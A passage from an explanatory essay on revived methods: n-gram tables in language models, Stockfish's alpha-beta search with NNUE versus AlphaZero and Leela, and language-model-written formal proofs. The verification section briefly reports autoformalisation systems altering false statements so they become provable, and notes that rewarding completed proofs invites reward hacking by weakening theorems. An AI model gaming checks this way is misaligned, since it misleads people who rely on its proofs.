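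The design also suits current hardware. A network chooses its experts using vectors it has just computed, but Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens. A program can therefore fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a GPU's, while the GPU is still working on the first layer. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed two small models by 2 to 3 per cent.

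### Weaker gains in other groups' tests

Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the experiment at a fixed number of parameters in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The error was again lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in n-gram tables, but the average score on nine benchmarks was 58.2 with the tables and 58.5 with experts alone. One possible reason is that the Qwen models were trained on 300 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek's on about 70, and a network trained on more text may learn the common phrases without the tables.

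In a separate experiment, adding tables on top of the experts raised the average score from 50.2 to 53.6. Making the tables four times larger lowered the error further, and scores on Chinese tests kept rising, but the average slipped to 53.3.

*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from DeepSeek's, also compared Engram with experts alone at equal size. Engram was half a point ahead in models with 2.8 billion parameters and half a point behind in models with 0.9 billion. The smaller models fell behind because of a nine-point drop on a single test of yes-or-no questions, without which Engram would have been slightly ahead. The evidence for replacing experts with tables therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek's own models. There is a stronger case for adding tables, because they use cheap memory and hardly any computation.

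Some models don't benefit from the tables. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the small Metis-1.6 models, describes gates that had almost closed by the end of training, with values of 0.014 or less. The developer removed the tables before release, which cut the larger model from 24.4 to 20.8 GB. The report suggests that the short convolutions in the models' Mamba-2 layers already combined neighbouring tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's delta-rule layers contain similar convolutions and its tables still helped, though they were also much larger. In image generation, every version with Engram produced worse pictures than the plain model, according to *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026).

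### Released models and rare phrases

Two large models released in 2026 contain n-gram tables. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in tables and 125 billion elsewhere. It also uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and most of its weight matrices were trained with Muon. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in tables, which it looks up by the last two, three and four tokens (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). It has 552 billion elsewhere, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, so the tables hold about 26 per cent of the total, close to the share that worked best in the smaller experiments.

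In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what DeepSeek's tables contribute by setting them to zero. Accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. The test shows that this model stores much of its knowledge in its tables, but it overstates the value of having them, since a model trained without tables would have stored some of those facts elsewhere.

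The tables matter most for rare phrases. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables, giving extra precision to the most frequently used rows worked worse than choosing rows at random. The builders of the old count tables saved space by dropping rare sequences, but that would be a mistake in a neural model because the rest of the network handles common phrases well without the tables.

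Rare phrases are also the hardest to learn because each appears only a few times in training. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) gives this as one reason enlarging the tables stops helping. In models of about a billion parameters, its redesigned tables scored up to 3 or 4 points higher than strong alternatives and took up less space.

### Later versions

*Memory Grafting* fills the table using a larger, already trained model. It runs that model on the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens and stores the vector for each sequence's last token. The smaller model then looks for the longest stored sequence that matches the end of its text, much as backoff does, and uses an ordinary Engram table if there is none. At 2.8 billion trainable parameters, *Memory Grafting* scored 53.9 on average, compared with 52.4 for plain Engram and 52.0 for experts alone. The comparison leaves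 out the compute used to train the larger model, which is reasonable if that model already exists.

Exact matching also avoids collisions, which *TF-Engram* (2026) describes as the main weakness of hashed tables for storing fixed phrases. The paper proposes keeping a much larger memory on solid-state disks instead. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses exact matching to update facts. It stores a correction for each chosen sequence and adds it whenever that sequence appears, leaving the original tables unchanged.

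*The COUNT* (2026) comes closest to the old method. It counts which tokens follow each sequence, as an n-gram model does, and converts the resulting probabilities into a vector that the neural network takes as input. The network still makes the final prediction, which can differ from what the counts alone would predict.

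## Alpha-beta search in chess: an old search with a small neural network

Stockfish, the strongest chess program of recent years, uses a small neural network to estimate how good each position is. Alpha-beta search, which dates from the 1950s, then uses these estimates to choose a move. This reverses the roles in the n-gram hybrids, where a table supplies information and a neural network makes the final prediction. Between 2017 and 2020, programs with large networks and a different search seemed to be overtaking those that used alpha-beta search.

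### Minimax and the branches it can skip

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. It can't follow most games to the end, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there, with higher numbers better for White. Minimax carries the scores back up the tree by assuming that White always picks the highest available score and Black the lowest. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each:

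| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

White should play A, but the program can establish this without all four scores. After finding that A is worth 3, it checks the first reply to B and gets a 2. Black can therefore hold B to 2 or less, so the program skips the second reply. Alpha-beta search does this throughout the tree. It tracks alpha, the score White is already sure of, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to, and drops a branch once that branch can no longer affect the choice. The result is always the same as with full minimax.

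The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have needed all four scores. In the best case it looks at the best move first in every position. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it then needs only one move at each of White's turns, but all of Black's replies. To prove that White can't get more, it needs one reply at each of Black's turns, but all of White's moves. With 35 legal moves per position and a depth of eight, four moves by each side, each proof takes 35⁴ final positions. The two proofs share one position, so the total is

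35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249

If each position has 35 legal moves, a full minimax search eight moves ahead (four by each side) has to evaluate 35⁸, or about 2.25 × 10¹², positions. At 60 million positions a second, that would take over ten hours, while alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would take a twentieth of a second. Real programs have to guess which move is best, so they save less time.

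### Hand-written evaluation

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used alpha-beta search, and so did the strongest programs for the next twenty years, so computation was not what held the method back in chess. These programs scored positions with evaluation functions that strong players and programmers had written and tuned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish's evaluation function as a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Such a sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish plays out captures and checks before applying it.

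Stockfish also skips branches that are probably bad, without proving that they are. For example, if a side would still be doing well after passing its turn, a real move would probably be at least as good, so the program stops searching that branch.

How well alpha-beta search plays depends on the scores it receives. According to the book *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules for scoring positions in Go, and programs had to learn from games.

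### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced both the evaluation and the search. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. A Monte Carlo tree search then explores the promising moves. It repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position, at each step picking the move with the highest value of

Q + c p √N / (1 + n)

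Here Q is the move's average result so far, p is the probability the network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. A move with Q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, tried 60 times, scores 0.18. A move with Q = 0.05 and p = 0.1, tried only twice, scores 0.38, so the search tries it next. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, starting from random moves, while its network learned to predict the results of the games and the moves the search tried most often.

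In December 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Some critics thought that the fixed time of one minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage. Silver, Hubert and colleagues responded in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) with a 1,000-game match at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points.

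AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. Chess.com reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and that Stockfish outscored it only when given about 30 times as much time. Silver's group wrote that the result cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess.

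DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open program with the same design. It plays in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where each season ends with a 100-game Superfinal between the two best programs. AllieStein, which appears once in the table, also uses an AlphaZero-style neural network.

| Season | End of final | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Stockfish's evaluation |
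|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | Hand-written |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | Hand-written |
| 16 | October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | Hand-written |
| 17 | April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | Hand-written |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | Hand-written |
| 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | Neural network |

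Stockfish won three of the five finals that it played with its hand-written evaluation, including Season 18, so any decline of the older design after AlphaZero's match and Leela's second title was short and disputable. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler considered the two programs extremely close in strength even in the final that Leela won in 2020. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he describes Stockfish as deadly in open, tactical positions and Leela as better in slow, blocked ones. White won both games in seven of the pairs, and in those games Stockfish took an average of 62 moves to win, while Leela took 134.

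### NNUE: a network that updates one piece at a time

Stockfish's neural network came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Most strong shogi programs also scored positions with a weighted sum, which is fast but can't represent features whose value depends on one another. In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) proposed a neural network that could represent such features and still ran about as fast on an ordinary processor (CPU). The method is called NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse.

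Each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact that combines the square of a player's king with the kind and square of another piece. There are 64 king squares, 10 kinds of piece and 64 squares for the piece, which gives 40,960 inputs for each player, as the blog post *NNUE* explains. At most 30 of them are "yes" at once, because the board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer has a column of weights for each input and adds up the columns for the inputs that are "yes".

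When a knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts the first fact's column from the sum and adds the second's. For example, subtracting (1, 3) for the old square from (5, −2) and adding (2, −1) for the new one gives (6, −6). In the first version in Stockfish, each column had 256 numbers. Updating the sums for both players after a simple move took about 1,000 additions and subtractions, compared with up to about 15,000 for starting again. The program recalculates a player's whole sum only when that player's king moves. The first layer had about 10 million weights and the later layers only about 17,000, so most of the network's weights needed almost no computation.

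In *Don't understand NNUE*, Muller points out that the first layer is a version of an older tool, the piece-square table, which gives each piece a value for each square. The nonlinear layers after it let the network evaluate combinations of pieces.

The design suits alpha-beta search because most positions in the search differ from the previous one by a single move. Each score also affects which branch the program examines next, so the program evaluates positions one at a time. This works better on a CPU than on a GPU.

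A neural network might still have worked poorly with minimax, because a single wrong score can pass all the way up the tree, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many scores. For example, if a network gave the first reply to B an 8 instead of a 2, White would choose B. In practice, the benefit of better evaluation outweighed such errors.

### The gain in August 2020

Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer, added NNUE to Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. Some shogi programs already combined NNUE with a search based on Stockfish's. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote one of these programs, predicted a gain of around 100 Elo points almost a year in advance.

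On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the main program. The version with the network was 93 Elo points stronger than the version with the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games with eight processor threads each. Both versions used the same search, which is good evidence that the evaluation caused the gain. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network roughly halved the search speed, to 50 million positions a second. The better position scores more than made up for the lost speed. Copeland puts the improvement over the previous release at more than 100 points, or about two years of normal progress.

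Fast games against an older version of the same program may exaggerate the gain against other opponents. In a 600-game tournament that Chess.com ran before the merger, Leela finished narrowly ahead of Stockfish with NNUE, which finished narrowly ahead of Stockfish 11. Copeland calls the three nearly indistinguishable. In the Superfinals, Stockfish's lead over Leela grew from seven points in Season 18 to only nine in Season 19, although Leela had also improved.

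The network also changed how Stockfish played. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler was most surprised that it defended better than the old version, since defence is not a particular strength of self-taught programs. Stockfish won the Season 20 superfinal 53–47. The score was level after 70 games, but Stockfish won nine of the last 30 and lost three. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* attributes this to its skill in the most unbalanced openings, which were played last. Komodo, another established chess program, also became significantly stronger with NNUE.

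At first Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation for some positions. The developers removed it in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. The removal fits the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", which uses chess as an example, although the search still contains many hand-designed shortcuts.

Alpha-beta search can be described as an old method that stayed competitive after a neural network replaced its weakest part. It doesn't strictly count as a revival, because Stockfish's developers never stopped working on it and the engine had regained the title before they added the network.

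### Training on Leela's judgements

Stockfish's first networks learned from positions that Stockfish itself had evaluated by searching several moves ahead. A network trained this way can estimate in one step what the old program needed a search to find. For Stockfish 14, released in 2021, the developers added billions of positions evaluated by Leela to the training data. When they announced Stockfish 17, they called Leela's data "essential". For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network.

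Stockfish's success is partly due to Leela. Leela's large neural network, which learned through self-play as AlphaZero did, evaluates positions well but slowly. Stockfish's small network learns to approximate those evaluations and runs fast enough for alpha-beta search. Matches between the two programs compare two ways of using neural networks, and they can't show how well alpha-beta search would do without what Leela learned.

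### Twelve titles on unequal hardware

Stockfish has won all twelve TCEC seasons from Season 18 to Season 29. In the latest final, in 2026, it beat a newer program, Reckless, 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, as Chessdom reports. Leela lost the previous six finals to Stockfish, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points. Leela did not reach the 2026 final, but it scored 50 per cent against Stockfish earlier in the season. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, discounts that result because the two played so few games.

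AlphaZero has not played Stockfish publicly since 2018, but a current Stockfish would very probably beat the AlphaZero of that year. Stockfish's developers measured Stockfish 14 as already at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading program of 2016, while AlphaZero led Stockfish 8 by only about 50. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable margin, because Elo gaps depend on the opponents and the speed of the games.

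The two designs are harder to compare because they run on different hardware. Stockfish runs on CPUs and can't use a GPU, while Leela relies on one. In the 2018 match, Stockfish and AlphaZero each had 44 CPU cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's neural-network chips, each roughly as fast as a high-end GPU of the time. This favoured AlphaZero, but it doesn't easily explain the result, since AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

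TCEC's organisers choose how much of each kind of hardware to provide. In Season 17 they gave CPU programs 88 cores and GPU programs four graphics cards. There is no standard way to equate the two, and Leela, which won by five points, might have lost with fewer cards. Stockfish's recent wins by 14 points or more are harder to attribute to the choice of hardware, but the programs still didn't compete at equal cost. Comparing them by the number of positions searched doesn't solve the problem, because one of Leela's evaluations takes far more computation than one of Stockfish's. Matching the price of the machines or their electricity use would be fairer.

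The computation used for training also complicates the comparison. Developers could train a good network in a couple of hours with the tools introduced for Stockfish 14, but that time excludes the computation used to train Leela and to score positions with it. Training computation matters less to someone who only wants to analyse a game on a laptop without a powerful GPU. Stockfish is the better choice for them because Leela's large network runs slowly on such a machine.

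## Formal verification: machine-checked proofs once language models write them

Formal verification uses proofs to show that a program behaves as intended on every permitted input. For decades it took so much expert labour that only a few projects could use it. In AI systems that do this work, a language model writes the proof and a much older kind of program checks it, much as Stockfish uses a neural network to score positions and an older search to pick the move. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, published verification results for 123 existing software libraries.

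### A small program and its proof

For example, a program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x < 0 and x otherwise.

A specification states what the program should do. Here it could require that the result is never negative and equals x or −x. The proof has two cases. If x < 0, the program returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise it returns x, which is at least zero. The program therefore meets the specification for every whole number, whereas a test checks one number at a time.

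The proof also depends on a model, a mathematical description of how the program runs. This model assumes that numbers can be any size, but a computer that stores each number in 8 bits can only hold those from −128 to 127. Negating −128 should give 128, which doesn't fit, so a typical processor wraps it round to −128. The program then returns a negative number, even though the proof is valid for its model.

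The specification can also be flawed. If it required only that the result not be negative, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) provide a formal language for all three parts. A small component called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The software that helps people write proofs doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. Lean has several independent kernels, according to its chief architect, de Moura, so users can check an important proof with more than one.

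### From program logic to seL4

Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 showed how to reason about a program one instruction at a time. Hoare wrote statements of the form

{P} program {Q}

which means that if P is true before the program runs, and the program finishes, Q is true afterwards. His rule for storing a value works backwards. For r ≥ 0 to hold after the instruction r := −x, −x ≥ 0 must hold before it. The program above only reaches that instruction when x < 0, so the condition is met.

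Loops are harder to verify because the proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Suppose a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, where s is the total so far and i is the last number added. The invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. At i = 4 the total is 10, and adding 5 gives 15, which is 5 × 6/2. Checking an invariant is routine, but somebody has to think of it first, and the invariants of real programs are far more complicated than this one.

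Proof assistants eventually made large proofs possible. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)* lists two landmarks from 2005, both in Rocq. One was a proof of the four-colour theorem of about 60,000 lines, and the other was CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

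The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The engineers spent roughly ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code (Langley, *We have proof automation now*, 2026).

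Earlier attempts to cut this labour relied on solvers, programs that search for simple proofs automatically. Langley writes that a solver can run for hours with no sign of whether it will finish, so users learn to structure their code to suit what the solver can handle. Dafny, a language built around such a solver, still often needs users to supply invariants and other hints.

Researchers kept working on formal verification, but most software developers never adopted it. Its recent growth is therefore more the spread of a labor-intensive method than a revival.

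### Why an unreliable prover is acceptable

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models can write proofs despite making mistakes. It "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100, and the checker will identify the valid proof. Ordinary code has no equivalent check, since a wrong program can look right and pass its tests.

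Langley adds that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, so nobody needs to read the proof. He gives two exceptions. Engineers have to repair the proof whenever the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Language models could take over much of the repair work, and in his limited tests they avoided the memory problem.

The first results still needed a lot of human help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many difficult steps alone but needed a "project manager". By June 2026, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, had reported a larger project by Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore. Sergey verified the part of the Move programming language that controls which code may use or change a piece of data. The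 work took 27 working days with Claude, compared with an estimated five or six months without it. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the problem that AI now finds and exploits software bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice. Anthropic's researchers and Theorem began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data into a library and checks for crashes. It can try billions of inputs, but there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs under 64 MB.

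Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Each theorem states that for *every* input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error (an improper use of memory). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs took a few weeks and cover 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

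The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Verifying machine code removes the need to trust the compiler or rewrite the library in another language, but it makes the proofs very long. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

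A few weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, because the projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while a no-crash proof misses wrong answers unless the fuzz test happens to check them. The Anthropic post also has fifteen authors, so a few weeks could mean about a person-year of work. Even so, experts working by hand would have needed far longer to produce proofs for this many libraries.

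A proof attempt can't succeed if the theorem is false, so attempts also expose bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For libraries that needed fixes, the proof applies to the patched code. Language models also find many bugs when they simply look for them, so these discoveries don't show that proving is a better way to find bugs than the alternatives at equal cost. But a proof adds the assurance that no bugs of a given kind remain.

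Two further results showed more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that the interpreter matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers ran both interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results matched for 99.95 per cent of them. The other 850 or so were known exceptions.

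The 239 no-crash theorems assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They also assume that each program contains all the library code it needs, whereas most installed programs load shared libraries when they start. They do not cover faulty hardware or parts of a library that the fuzz tests never call. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so the success rate cannot be calculated from the 239 theorems alone.

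### x86 programs, Signal and mathematics

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86, which has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates the difference with a routine that compares two pieces of text. The simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions, while the x86 version that the standard Linux library uses on Zellic's machine has 316.

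The Zellic proof, written in Lean, covers the whole run of a program from loading to exit. It assumes one processor and an operating system on which memory requests never fail, and it allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins. The project, which had started only six weeks earlier, supports the claim that x86 proofs are feasible but does not yet show that they are possible for a hundred libraries.

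In November, Google DeepMind applied the same approach to more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of the unmodified ARM machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof.

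Proofs that take little human effort can also change how people write software. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. Assembly can be very fast, but developers usually avoid writing much of it because it is hard to review. Each algorithm in the library has a Lean proof that its code matches its specification and that its running time does not reveal secret data. The library supports six instruction sets, and writing all those proofs by hand would hardly have been practical.

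Mathematicians use the same tools. Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Claude's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

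A kernel checks whether a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes getting the specification and the model right. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but much of their evidence comes from other groups.

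In the SysMoBench benchmark, language models describe real systems in TLA+, a formal language often used for systems with many parts running at once. The descriptions scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on conformance to the systems' code. When Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A proof based on it could be valid and still miss a bug in the database.

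In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They took reasoning steps that were nearly all correct, altered each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions. If an automatic prover could prove the translation of a false step, the system had almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

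One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3² × 5 = 45. The altered step replaced 45 with 51. A system called Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

All four systems fine-tuned for autoformalisation often "corrected" false statements in this way, and those that translated correct steps best did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less. This is encouraging because Anthropic, for one, used a general-purpose model for its proofs. But the test catches only errors that the prover can expose, so the true rate of unfaithful translations may be higher.

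Small differences in wording can ruin a statement. *The Faithfulness Gap (2026)* illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Reversing the order gives the statement that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both statements as well formed.

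Tolmach and Klaus cite a test on graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original English. The original English can also be flawed. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists 18 English statements in its own benchmark that were false, lacked context or used an undefined term.

Published work has the same problem. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem claimed in the paper, according to Novaknown. In software, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system whose developers had announced that all its core components were formally verified. The verification had covered only certain properties of certain parts.

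Training could make matters worse if developers reward a model for completing proofs, because the model can earn the reward by weakening the theorem, a form of reward hacking.

### Checking the model and the specification

The proofs are still useful, because people can check the model and the specification separately. One way to get a reliable model is to translate the program using fixed rules instead of having a language model interpret the code. Correcting a mistake in a rule then fixes every translation that used the rule. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes such a system. Its developers turn a published cryptographic standard into a specification and the program into a model, and then prove that the two agree. Proofs about machine code avoid translating the source. They need a model of the processor, but engineers can reuse it for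 every program.

Developers can also test a model by running it and the real program on the same inputs. In the absolute-value example, trying all 256 possible 8-bit numbers would expose the failure at −128. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from CPython into Lean and tested each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A different agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered 16 per cent of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Testing can still miss rare differences, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that the model matches the program.

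A person still has to read the specification. The Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof. Reviewing that much text is feasible, but it is three times as long as the C code of seL4, and reviewers make mistakes. It helps to test the specification on programs known to be wrong. For example, a specification is too weak if it accepts a program that always returns 0.

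Anthropic and Theorem mostly avoided the problem by using existing fuzz tests and proving that a program does not crash, a property that is hard to misstate. This gives a weaker guarantee. Stronger guarantees are more practical for cryptography and file compression, because published standards already define the right answer in detail. Most software has no such standard. Andrews and Zhang point out that even Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. For programs without a standard, and still more for neural networks, somebody has to define correct behaviour before a language model can prove that a system meets that definition.

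## What the revivals have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the eight methods. Its row on second-order methods describes GPTQ rather than Muon, because curvature may explain little of Muon's success. Alpha-beta search and formal verification are revivals only in a loose sense, since their specialists never stopped developing them.

| Method | What made it costly | What removed the cost | What survived | How it returned |
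|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space models | Computing and storing a long chain of matrix powers | Matrix algebra, then a parallel scan and matrix multiplications that suit GPUs | The linear state equation | Mostly in hybrids with attention |
| Sparse coding | A separate search for every input | A trained encoder that approximates the search | The dictionary and the sparse code | Alone, to examine networks |
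| Influence functions | Inverting the Hessian | A compact approximation that serves every query | The formula | Alone, to trace a network's behaviour to its training data |
| Second-order methods (GPTQ) | Inverting the Hessian | A separate small problem for each layer, with one order for all rows | The Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas | Alone, to compress networks |
| Evolution strategies | Very many trials per update | Pretrained models that need few trials, and cheaper noise | Random changes, weighted by their scores | Alone, to fine-tune networks |
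| N-gram tables | Storing counts of long sequences | Hashing, and cheap ordinary memory | Lookup by the last few tokens, without the counts | Inside neural networks |
| Alpha-beta search | Expert labour on evaluation functions | A small neural network that a CPU can update quickly | The search | Hybrid |
| Formal verification | Years of expert labour on proofs | Language models that write the proofs | The proof checker | Hybrid |

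Whether a revived method is used alone depends on what it does. State-space models, n-gram tables, alpha-beta search and formal verification perform a task directly, such as predicting text or choosing a move, and each is now usually combined with a neural network for that task. The other four methods examine, compress or train a network, and they can be used alone. Pure Mamba models fit this division less neatly because they match transformers on average scores without being combined with them, falling behind mainly at exact recall. Sparse autoencoders also fit less neatly because they are themselves small neural networks.

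Six of the methods needed too much computation or memory. Faster chips helped all six, but researchers also had to change the calculation in five of them. The exception is evolution strategies, where pretrained models made the biggest difference. Qiu's group succeeded even without EGGROLL's more efficient noise. The remaining two methods needed too much expert labour, and neural networks took over part of that work.

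Whether a shortcut is exact or approximate doesn't predict how well a revived method works. S4's algebra leaves the answer unchanged, while sparse autoencoders and EK-FAC only approximate the original calculation, and their results are among the most disputed. But GPTQ also approximates, and it clearly beat simple rounding. How much of the original method survived doesn't predict success either. Influence functions kept their formula and have mixed results, whereas Engram dropped the counts and is now part of large released models.

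### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works for a while, but soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it, above all search and learning, perform better. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

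Stockfish fits Sutton's argument well. He used Deep Blue's win in 1997 as an example of search beating human chess knowledge, though he noted that learning had played little part in it. Stockfish's developers later added learning, which made their hand-written evaluation function unnecessary. Evolution strategies also fit, because they are about as general as a method can be and need only a score. Formal verification fits too, if we count hand-written proofs as the human knowledge that a general method replaced.

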